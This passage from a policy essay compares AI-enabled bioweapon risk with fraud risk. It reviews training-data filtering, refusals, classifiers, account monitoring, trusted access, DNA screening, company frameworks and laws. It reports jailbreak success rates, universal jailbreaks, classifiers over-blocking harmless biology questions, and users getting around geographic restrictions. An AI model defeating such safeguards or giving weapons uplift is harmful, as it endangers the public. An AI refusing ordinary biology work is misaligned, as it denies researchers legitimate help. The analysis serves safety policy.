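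The calculation changes if some attackers are much more capable than others. An August 2026 report by the research organisation RAND sorts possible attackers into six profiles, from individuals with few resources to states nearly as advanced as the United States. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND thinks that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but will mostly fail against states, which have to be deterred instead. Suppose two of the 20 attempts came from states that got past each barrier 90 percent of the time. On average, about 1.5 of those two attempts would get past every barrier, compared with about 0.14 of the other 18.

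RAND proposes nine defences that restrict information or materials, detect misuse, or deter attackers (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). AI companies can help restrict information and detect misuse, but most of the rest depends on governments, scientists and other industries.

### Leaving material out of training

A developer can remove dangerous documents from the data before training a model. In an experiment that Anthropic researchers reported in August 2025, this lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). The model's scores on ordinary subjects hardly changed. But the model did poorly on the harmful-knowledge test even without filtering, so the experiment does not show how well filtering would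 work on a leading model.

Anthropic also removed some material from the training data of its commercial models, and its February 2026 risk report says this held back their biology scores somewhat. The method is limited because much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps doctors and vaccine researchers. A capable model may also infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

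### Refusals and classifiers

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This stops people who ask openly and give up when refused, but it is weak protection against anyone more determined. According to the risk report, publicly known jailbreaks can overcome the refusals of most current models if they have no other safeguards.

Classifiers provide a second check by reading the user's requests and the model's answers as they appear. They are separate programs and can stop an answer that the model would otherwise give. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested this approach with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and made the model about 24 percent more expensive to run. By January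 2026, a newer version refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary requests and cost far less.

Biologists may face a much higher refusal rate than these averages. If 2 percent of requests concerned biology and all the mistaken refusals fell on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.38 percent would mean that the classifier blocked 19 percent of harmless biology questions. An overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean that it blocked 2.5 percent.

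Machine-generated attacks are also easier to stop than attacks devised by inventive people. In February 2025, 339 people took part in Anthropic's public challenge to get past a set of classifiers. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any question in the forbidden area.

OpenAI reported in April 2025 that a similar monitor blocked 98.7 percent of the risky conversations its testers produced with the o3 model. If the remaining 1.3 percent got through at random, someone who needed answers to 40 questions would have a 59 percent chance of getting no answers and about a 10 percent chance of getting more than one. But failures are not random when an attacker has found a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test did not include people who change their approach after a block.

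The best independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes on one model to more than seven hours on another released six months later. Classifiers and similar safeguards can therefore make misuse much harder, though a skilled team with enough time can still defeat them.

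Seven hours of expert work would deter many beginners but few states. How long a jailbreak keeps working after it is found also matters. Anthropic assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so a method that works for a day is of limited use. In 2025 the company predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it had found no such jailbreaks in more than six months, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix jailbreaks that testers reported privately.

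Anthropic tries to find such weaknesses before criminals do by paying outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. On average, more than 100 people a month have taken part. The company also hires firms to look for jailbreaks on sale in hidden parts of the internet. Anthropic accepts that these searches may miss a method that somebody keeps secret. It also says it is unsure of the assumption behind its priorities, since someone might get a useful plan in a single session and carry it out without further help.

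### Monitoring accounts and protecting model files

A classifier usually judges one conversation, while investigators can look at everything an account has done. This matters in biology because each request in a worrying project may look harmless. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said it had given less priority to searching past conversations for jailbreaks with slower, more thorough programs, because the results had not been useful enough. By September, after investigating the five cases of possible biological misuse, it was arguing that companies need to keep records to find misuse at all, Bettelheim and Owens report. These positions are compatible, since investigators need records even if automatic searches of them find little.

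Keeping records to monitor for misuse reduces users' privacy. A drug company, for example, may not want an AI provider to store its questions about an unannounced medicine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users of the company's Mythos models must by default let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic is introducing a way to monitor data stored on the customer's own systems, so that it would not have to keep a copy.

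All these safeguards depend on the model staying on the developer's computers. Anyone who stole the model's files could run it without classifiers or monitoring. Anthropic keeps the files of its more capable models under stronger security and believes that most attackers would find them difficult to steal. It does not claim that this security would stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

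### How Anthropic's limits developed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that included classifiers and stronger security for model files. The company had not established that the model was dangerous, but it was no longer comfortable ruling that out.

One reason Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections was a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders gave the plans an average of 25 percent when their writers had only the internet, 42 percent when they also had Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent when they had Opus 4. The average with Opus 4 was about 2.5 times the internet-only average, slightly below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its warning level. But the margin of error on the Opus 4 score was 13 points, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from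 2 to 3 times. Every plan contained errors serious enough to make it fail. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections.

The February 2026 risk report, which covered all the company's models, rated their contribution to the risk of a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of weapons, which would take more expertise to develop, as low but much more uncertain. At that time, the company's only specific measure against the risk from new kinds of weapons was to keep testing what its models could do.

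Anthropic was judging its own products, and readers can't check all of its reasoning because it removed some passages for public safety. In the later case of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR's external *Review of the CB risk determination* criticised Anthropic because it let other organisations assess a near-final version for several kinds of risk but did not disclose any such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers thought an independent check was especially important because Anthropic had become less confident of its own conclusion.

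That loss of confidence was already clear in June 2026, when Anthropic found it harder than before to say that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's higher danger level. Anthropic released the same generation of technology to the public as Claude Fable 5, but blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's tests indicated the model could give a malicious user abilities they could not find anywhere else. If that is right, the model posed a marginal risk as well as giving uplift.

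When a question triggered Fable 5's classifier, the user got an answer from Claude Opus 5, a weaker model, instead of a refusal. This made false alarms less annoying, but someone whose question about a blood test was wrongly flagged still got the weaker model. Anthropic said it accepted this because the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions diverted to Opus 5 fell by about 85 percent. Most questions about health and schoolwork now reach Fable, but those on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules do not. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it did not publish how many the classifier misses, so readers cannot tell whether the change made misuse easier.

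By November 2026 Anthropic was offering one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is public and has strong biology safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations Anthropic has approved, including some in biomedical research. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks that triggered the safeguards. The average loss of performance across science is therefore small, but it is concentrated in a few fields.

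### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI has used a similar combination of safeguards since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether an answer would be dangerous. The company can also suspend accounts and has said it may notify the police in extreme cases.

The help page on the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the usual safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing useful work. Selected institutions with a service agreement can therefore apply for a less restricted version. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove who they are, where they work and that they are authorised to apply for their organisation. They must also explain what they intend to do.

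Google took a comparable precaution in August 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google's tests had shown that the model knew enough about dangerous technical subjects to reach an early warning level, so the company added safeguards while it continued to assess whether the model could give serious help. It did not publish how often the safeguards worked. Google DeepMind has also limited access to AlphaFold 3, a specialised biology model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Academics have to apply for the model's files and may not use them commercially. Commercial interests probably explain much of that restriction, though the company also consulted biosecurity experts before the release.

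The companies' published evidence is hard to compare because each company chose its own test questions and definition of a harmful answer. A 98.7 percent block rate at one company and a 4.4 percent jailbreak rate at another do not show which has better safeguards.

### Classifiers cannot read intent

Better classifiers can reduce false alarms about blood tests and homework. Dual-use research is a harder problem because an honest scientist and an attacker may ask the same question. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines also have to grow the germ they want to protect people from.

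Blocking biology requests that could serve either medicine or an attack hinders medicine, but allowing them sometimes helps an attacker. Anthropic has mostly chosen to block them in its most capable public models. *Expanding support for scientists*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, said that biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to its Opus models, although the company had enrolled the first participants in a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos.

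Blocking may also lead to deaths by delaying drugs, but nobody can identify the patients who would have recovered if a drug had arrived a year sooner. A company can therefore easily be too cautious, since people would blame it for an attack but not for a slower cure. However, it also loses customers when it blocks too much, which gives it a reason to be less cautious.

A classifier lacks evidence of who is asking a question and why. The industry's main way to get some is trusted access, in which a company checks a person or institution once and then allows that user to ask questions it would refuse from the public.

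Every approved account is a possible route for misuse. One large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers, according to the February risk report. Suppose each exempt user has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of the account. With 10,000 users, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 10 percent. The chance of a catastrophe would be far lower, because most misuse would fail. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted only individual employees who need it, rather than whole organisations, which reduces the number of people who could do harm.

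Vetting works best against outsiders. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker was an Army biodefence scientist, someone an access programme would probably approve. Anthropic also offers its models without these classifiers on secret US government networks, where users have security clearances. Getting a security clearance involves much more checking than a company could do, but millions of people hold one, so monitoring remains useful after approval.

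The system may also favour large institutions, because a university with a biosafety office can prove its credentials more easily than a small company, a new laboratory or a scientist in a poor country. Access may depend on governments too. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 because of export controls, and restored it to some US organisations after the government agreed. A research group that relied on the model would have had no say in this.

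### Models outside anyone's control

None of these checks applies to an open-weight model, and users can retrain it to stop refusing, so the developer has to build any lasting protection into the model before releasing it.

Filtering the training data is the most promising way to prevent biological misuse, because it is hard to add dangerous knowledge to a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of text), more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of protection had. Filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

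The protection was incomplete because the models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences. The result may not hold for much larger models, which learn more from each document and reason better about what they have not read. Someone with a lot of data and computing power could also train the missing knowledge back in, though they are less likely to need a chatbot's help.

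Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. That version was less capable than OpenAI's o3 and only slightly better than other open models, so the company concluded that the release would add little to the risk. This is a sensible way to test how much risk a single release adds, though it can miss risk that builds up gradually over many releases.

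Safeguards on closed models also become less effective over time, as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic thought classifiers were necessary for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If the best open-weight models are less than a year behind, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, some of them have probably passed that level of general ability by now. Classifiers on Claude can't stop anyone from using those models instead, but they still matter for the newest abilities, which open-weight models don't yet have.

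Specialised biology models, which are trained on biological data instead of ordinary text, are a separate gap. Many come from universities that release them freely. Epoch AI, a research group, found in early 2025 that only 3 percent of 375 such models had any safeguards. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that legitimate scientists should be able to apply for access to the data with the most potential for misuse, while the rest stays open. But open data has helped biology advance quickly, and restrictions could slow that progress.

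### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialised companies instead of making it themselves. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and have a specialist review anything suspicious. This screening works the same way whether the customer got help from a closed AI model, an open one or a textbook.

AI can also make screening harder. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested several screening programs on sequences designed by AI software and found that the programs did not reliably catch them. The researchers told the programs' makers before publishing, and most of the makers updated their software. The updated programs caught an average of 97 percent of the sequences that the researchers considered most likely to be dangerous. The researchers did not make any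 of the sequences, so the study did not measure how dangerous the missed ones were. They withheld the most sensitive details from the public, but other scientists can apply to see them.

The study suggests that companies can repair a weakness in their screening quickly, but this only helps if they screen at all. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have agreed to screen voluntarily, and the group has estimated that they account for about 80 percent of the market. Screening costs money, so a company that doesn't screen can charge less. A legal requirement to screen would remove that advantage, but the rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union are still largely voluntary or incomplete.

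| | Who the rules cover | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Researchers with federal funding, who would have to buy from companies that screen | 2024 framework under revision since a May 2025 executive order |
| United Kingdom | Companies that supply synthetic DNA, and their customers | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| European Union | Companies that supply sequences of concern | Binding rules proposed in December 2025 as part of the European Biotech Act |

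The US framework was due to take full effect in the spring of 2025. The executive order then gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace it, but the office missed the deadline. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for compulsory screening by suppliers to federally funded institutions. Even a strict version of this rule would not cover customers who used private money. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would instead place the duty on companies that sell DNA.

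The British guidance applies to sellers regardless of how their customers are funded, but it is voluntary. The European proposal would be the strongest of the three because it would bind sellers across the EU, but it will not become law unless the European Parliament and the member states agree on it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts estimated a much lower risk if screening were compulsory and AI companies had safeguards, but neither measure is fully in place.

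Screening companies also see only their own orders. RAND suggests that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies share warning signs, because signs that seem insignificant to each of them might form a pattern when combined. The dating-app fraud was hard to detect for the same reason. Sharing reports about scientists is more delicate, since most who trigger a warning will be innocent.

### Defences against any outbreak

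Public health measures can help even if every earlier barrier fails. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar germs in wastewater and hospital samples. Good ventilation and stocks of protective masks slow the spread of many airborne diseases, and factories that are ready to make new vaccines shorten the time until people are immune. These measures can work without anyone knowing whether an outbreak began with an attack, an accident or an animal.

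Developing vaccines faster can prevent many deaths. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete full trials received emergency approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments and health organisations have since adopted a goal of 100 days. In a 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Barnsley and colleagues estimated that vaccines within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths from Covid-19, assuming factories could have produced the doses fast enough.

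RAND also regards preparation as a deterrent, since an attacker has less reason to release a disease that doctors can quickly contain. This argument is strongest for states and organised groups that weigh the likely results. Preparation may not deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't expect to survive.

Anthropic is more pessimistic about defence. It argues that robust protection against biological weapons is hard to build and that AI is unlikely to help defenders as much as it helps attackers, unlike in computer security, where a company can fix a fault with an update. People can't become immune overnight, and a vaccine has to reach billions of them. But a defence that halved the deaths from an outbreak would still be very valuable, and it would also save lives in natural epidemics. Governments can therefore justify much of the spending on defence without settling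 how likely a biological attack is.

RAND expects the hardest of its nine defences to take more than four years to build. A dangerous ability that first appears in closed models can stay out of general circulation for perhaps a year before open-weight models catch up, so governments would have to start building the defences well before the ability appears. Several of the defences would also be weaker if the United States acted alone.

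## Why companies and laws treat the two risks differently

A bank that sets its fraud controls badly soon finds out, because the losses appear in its accounts. It can tighten a check, watch what happens, and loosen it again if too many honest customers complain. If a badly designed warning lets through an extra £1 million in fraud a month and the bank notices after three months, the mistake has cost about £3 million.

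AI companies can't adjust their safeguards against biological weapons this way. A safeguard that halved a yearly risk of 1 percent would prevent one attack every 200 years on average, so nobody would notice its benefit, and they would discover a failure only after an attack had harmed people.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its biological classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A bank whose fraud checks were off for 11 months would have noticed the missing money. Anthropic had no such signal, and the absence of a known attack is only weak evidence that nobody got dangerous help.

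### Acting before there is proof

The legal scholar Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that making people pay for the harm they cause works well if victims can identify who was responsible and that person can afford to pay. Otherwise, there is a stronger case for safety rules that apply in advance. A British bank can easily repay a customer £5,000 lost to fraud, but no AI company could pay for a pandemic like Covid-19, which Cutler and Summers expected to cost the United States alone $16 trillion. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to prevent harm on that scale.

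Shavell also pointed out that rules set in advance work badly if the regulator knows less about the danger than the people it regulates. AI companies usually know more about their models than governments do, which helps explain why the main laws on catastrophic AI risk let companies write many of their own rules.

Rules that apply in advance need a safety margin, because tests are imperfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 70 on some test. Models gain up to 5 points between rounds of testing, and a determined user can get up to 10 points more out of a model than the testers did. A company that wants to be safe then has to act at a score of 55. As a result, some models scoring between 55 and 70 will get safeguards they didn't need, which will inconvenience honest users.

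Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a safety margin in the form of "alert thresholds", which should warn the company before a model reaches a dangerous level between two full assessments. Anthropic went further in August 2026 and now acts as though its models can already give significant help with chemical or biological weapons, according to a news story on Webull.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also makes the connection with feedback explicit. When choosing which threats to prioritise, the company considers how hard it is to get early warning and respond, and it considers prevention more appropriate the harder this is. But it gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Bioterrorism has been rare and mostly limited in its effects, so the case for prioritising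 it rests on that exception, and therefore on the disputed evidence about how much AI helps attackers.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds for only a few dangers. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology, for example, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are good enough before releasing it. If the model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI has to stop developing it until it has specified adequate safeguards. A danger gets thresholds only if it meets all five of OpenAI's criteria. One is that it could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

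OpenAI currently applies thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Its framework does not assess fraud against the criteria, but the table shows what such an assessment might look like.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible: AI could lead to severe harm | Yes | Yes, if many losses add up |
| Measurable: tests can track the danger | Partly, using harmless stand-ins | Yes, more directly |
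| Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's level | Yes | Only as a total |
| Net new: impossible on that scale, for that person or at that cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if a novice could now succeed | Arguably, because of the lower cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can prevent or repair it | Yes | Mostly no |

Fraud risk is easier to measure than biological risk, as the phishing trials showed. It is also arguably net new. Although deception is old, the AI tool in one of those trials could research a stranger and write them a personal message for four cents, which nobody could do in 2021.

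Severity is harder to establish. If AI played a part in about $8 billion of the losses in Gallup's survey, AI-enabled fraud in the United States would have to grow 25-fold to reach $200 billion a year. The worldwide total would reach that level sooner. OpenAI's definition sets no time limit and does not require the losses to come from a single event, so an analyst could reasonably add up many small losses.

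The last criterion separates the two risks most clearly. A fraud can be sudden and irreparable for the victim, and UK banks recovered nothing in most of the claims that qualified for repayment. But fraud losses would take months or years to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and banks, police and telephone companies could respond long before then. An epidemic can also take months, but it may keep spreading while governments respond, and the deaths it causes are irreversible.

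A threshold for ordinary scams would also have little practical use. Thresholds are useful only before models have the dangerous ability, and small open-weight models can already write convincing personalized phishing emails. A threshold for that skill would apply to nearly every new model and would do nothing about the models people have already downloaded. A threshold might make more sense for an ability that would change the scale of fraud, such as running a large operation from the first message to the laundering of the money without human help.

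OpenAI's closest equivalent to a fraud threshold was its persuasion category, which it removed in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, but it did not say which criteria persuasion failed to meet.

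In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with part of the problem but thought OpenAI should at least have kept persuasion as a research subject. He also objected to a system that covers only specific, measurable threats that pass every test. His worry is reasonable, because such a system excludes any danger that nobody knows how to measure, however bad it might be. OpenAI has "Research Categories" for dangers that don't yet qualify, but they don't include persuasion.

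### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19.

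The policy has no threshold for fraud. Anthropic instead handles fraud and similar harms under its Usage Policy, which its customers agree to follow. When its investigators find a scam, they ban the accounts involved and use what they learn to improve detection.

Google DeepMind has a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in April 2026 it added a lower one for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. It also has an "exploratory" threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model would reach if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Everyday scams fall well short of that threshold, and Google's general rules cover them.

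Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security against theft for models that could help with manipulation and models that could help with weapons. For manipulation, it mentions the "lower velocity of harm" and the possibility of social defences, which both count against very expensive security. For weapons, it stresses how difficult some defences are to build, but it doesn't recommend stronger security because the people a model would help most are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft.

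All three companies measure how much a model helps with weapons against a fixed point in the past, so a gradual increase in risk over a series of releases doesn't go unnoticed. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, against the best AI models of 2023.

AI companies' policies also take competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if OpenAI announces the change, remains more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic lists what it will do by itself separately from the stricter standard it thinks the whole industry should meet, because it will not commit to that standard alone. The companies are open about competition, but their policies mean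 that the least careful company can affect everyone's safety margin.

Google DeepMind also considers how often people have misused models when it decides how strong its safeguards need to be. This makes sense for fraud, but in biology a low number of known attempts is not very reassuring, because the most careful attackers are the least likely to be counted.

Outsiders have little information for judging these decisions. The research organisation GovAI concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's new risk reports make it more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. This is a bigger weakness in biology because, unlike fraud, it has no yearly losses that anyone could use to check the company's judgement.

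### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned many of these voluntary promises into legal duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. They must publish and follow a safety framework, but they choose their own capability thresholds. The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so for them the maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

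The duties concern "catastrophic risk". In the text published by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm has to arise from "a single incident", and the model has to do one of three things:

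- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Theft here includes "theft by false pretense", the legal term for getting property by lying, so the law does cover some fraud. The FBI's total for losses in 2025 was almost 21 times the $1 billion threshold, and Gallup's estimate of yearly losses was 68 times the threshold. But the average complaint to the FBI was for $20,699, and about 48,000 losses of that size would add up to $1 billion. Even the $25 million deepfake theft from Arup was only one-fortieth of the threshold.

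The law does not define "incident", so a lawyer might argue that a whole campaign counts as one. The dating network that Anthropic discovered would probably still fall outside the law, partly because the studio's staff were running the scheme. The 25,000 people known to have talked to its AI personas would also have had to lose an average of $40,000 each for the law to apply.

The law treats similar losses very differently. If an AI system acting alone stole $1 billion from one bank, the law would count it as a catastrophe, but it would not if swindlers used AI to steal the same amount from 48,000 households, even though the households might suffer more. The distinction is still defensible if the purpose is to prevent harm that happens too quickly for anyone to respond, because the authorities would have time to act before the swindlers had robbed every household.

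Most known biological attacks would also fall below the law's threshold. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed or sickened 22 people. The 1984 restaurant contamination in Oregon made at least 751 people ill, but it would qualify only if more than 50 of those illnesses counted as serious injuries. But the law covers harm that a model might foreseeably contribute to, and a contagious disease could easily have more than 50 victims.

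SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. In the terms used earlier, the test is uplift over older sources rather than marginal risk compared with other models.

The reporting rules provide limited early warning. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. But misuse by a customer generally counts as an incident only if a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The five cases of possible biological misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026 apparently would not have qualified, because they caused no known harm. From January 2027 the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary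 of incidents, but it will contain little about near misses unless companies report them voluntarily.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so it also leaves out ordinary fraud. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts it with most state AI laws, which deal with matters such as discrimination and consumer deception. Fraud remains a crime whatever tools the criminal uses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the detailed rules. The department also supervises banks, so it will regulate both kinds of risk under very different laws.

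The future of both state laws is somewhat uncertain. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to the same law firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That would take a court or Congress.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Where fraud fits |
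| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only theft of over $1 billion in one incident, by AI without meaningful oversight |
| New York's RAISE Act | Final version signed in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same definition |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; companies may use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | Possibly under harmful manipulation, if the scale is large |

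The European approach is broader. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models because of "systemic risk", which can come from a model's wide reach as well as from a single disaster. The voluntary code explains how companies can meet those duties and lists four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation includes deceiving large numbers of people, so a huge automated scam could qualify, though the code seems to be aimed mainly at threats to democracy and fundamental rights. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies that break the Act's duties.

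The wording of a law can change what a company assesses. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, but the separate document it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements covers harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). Companies also try to influence the wording of laws. Anthropic has proposed a legal framework that gives priority to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and does not list fraud or manipulation.

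### The dispute over priorities

Some critics think the attention to catastrophes comes at the expense of people whom AI is already harming. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument against an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They were responding to fears about superhuman AI, not biological weapons, and their examples included exploited workers and a flood of synthetic media. The argument also applies to fraud, because millions of people lose money to scams every year, while nobody has yet died in an epidemic that a chatbot helped to start. In Gallup's survey, most households affected by scams said the experience had harmed their wellbeing.

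These critics can also point out that fear of a catastrophe could lead companies and officials to keep adding precautions indefinitely. If years without a catastrophe prove nothing, then no safety record can show that the precautions are sufficient.

People who give priority to biology reply that averages based on past harm leave out the worst cases. Suppose an attack that kills 1,000 people has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, which comes to an average of ten deaths a year. If attacks ten times as large are ten times as rare, each tenfold increase in size adds another ten deaths a year. Counting attacks of up to 100,000 deaths gives an average of 30 deaths a year, and counting those of up to 100 million gives 60. But if attacks ten times as large are only five times as rare, each increase adds twice as much as the one before, and the averages rise to 70 and 630.

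These numbers are invented, but they show why the disagreement is hard to settle. The average depends mostly on the largest attacks, and there is no data on those. Cirillo and Taleb (2020) found in *Tail risk of contagious diseases* that the death tolls of historical epidemics have such a heavy tail that their average is a poor guide to the future. The world's population sets an upper limit on deaths, but that limit is too high to be reassuring. A critic can fairly object that deliberate attacks may not follow the pattern of natural epidemics, and that a large enough imaginary disaster would outweigh any real suffering in a calculation like this.

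The two risks probably compete for money less than either side suggests, and repealing California's SB 53 would not help scam victims. Banks and telephone companies pay for much of the defence against fraud, and banks have a financial reason to do so when they must repay victims. Hardly anyone earns money by preventing a pandemic, so governments and AI companies have to fund that work deliberately.

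The critics' argument about political attention is stronger. Legislators have limited time, and in the UK the online platforms where most payment scams begin still pay nothing towards repaying victims. A law requiring them to contribute would probably help more people than adding fraud to a list of catastrophic risks, because that list applies to only a handful of companies, and many scams do not need those companies' best models.

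### Where the same measures help, and where they compete

Some measures reduce both risks. Anthropic has a single team that investigates scams, biological misuse and several other kinds of harm, and shares its findings with the authorities and other companies. Investigators can use the same skills for fraud and biological misuse because both require them to examine whole accounts. Both also require companies to pool their reports.

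Stricter identity checks would make it harder for scientists to get around Anthropic's geographic restrictions, as they did in all five biology cases, and for banned scammers to return with new accounts. The checks would be less effective against fraudsters than against scientists, because fraudsters are used to working with stolen identities. An AI company that collected millions of passports would also create a new target for identity thieves.

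A warning about a new scam does the most good if everyone reads it, including the people the scammers are targeting, while a warning about biological misuse may have to stay within a small group because publishing the details could teach other attackers. A system built for sharing one kind of warning may therefore not suit the other.

Companies also have to divide investigators' time between the two risks. A manager can count the scam accounts that a team closed last month and estimate how much money that saved, but can't count the epidemics the team prevented. If the company judges the team by measurable results, the team will tend to spend more of its time on fraud. If lawyers set the priorities to satisfy SB 53, it may spend more on biology instead. A company could avoid both problems by reserving some staff for biology, even in years with few cases, and judging them on whether they catch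 tests that colleagues secretly set.
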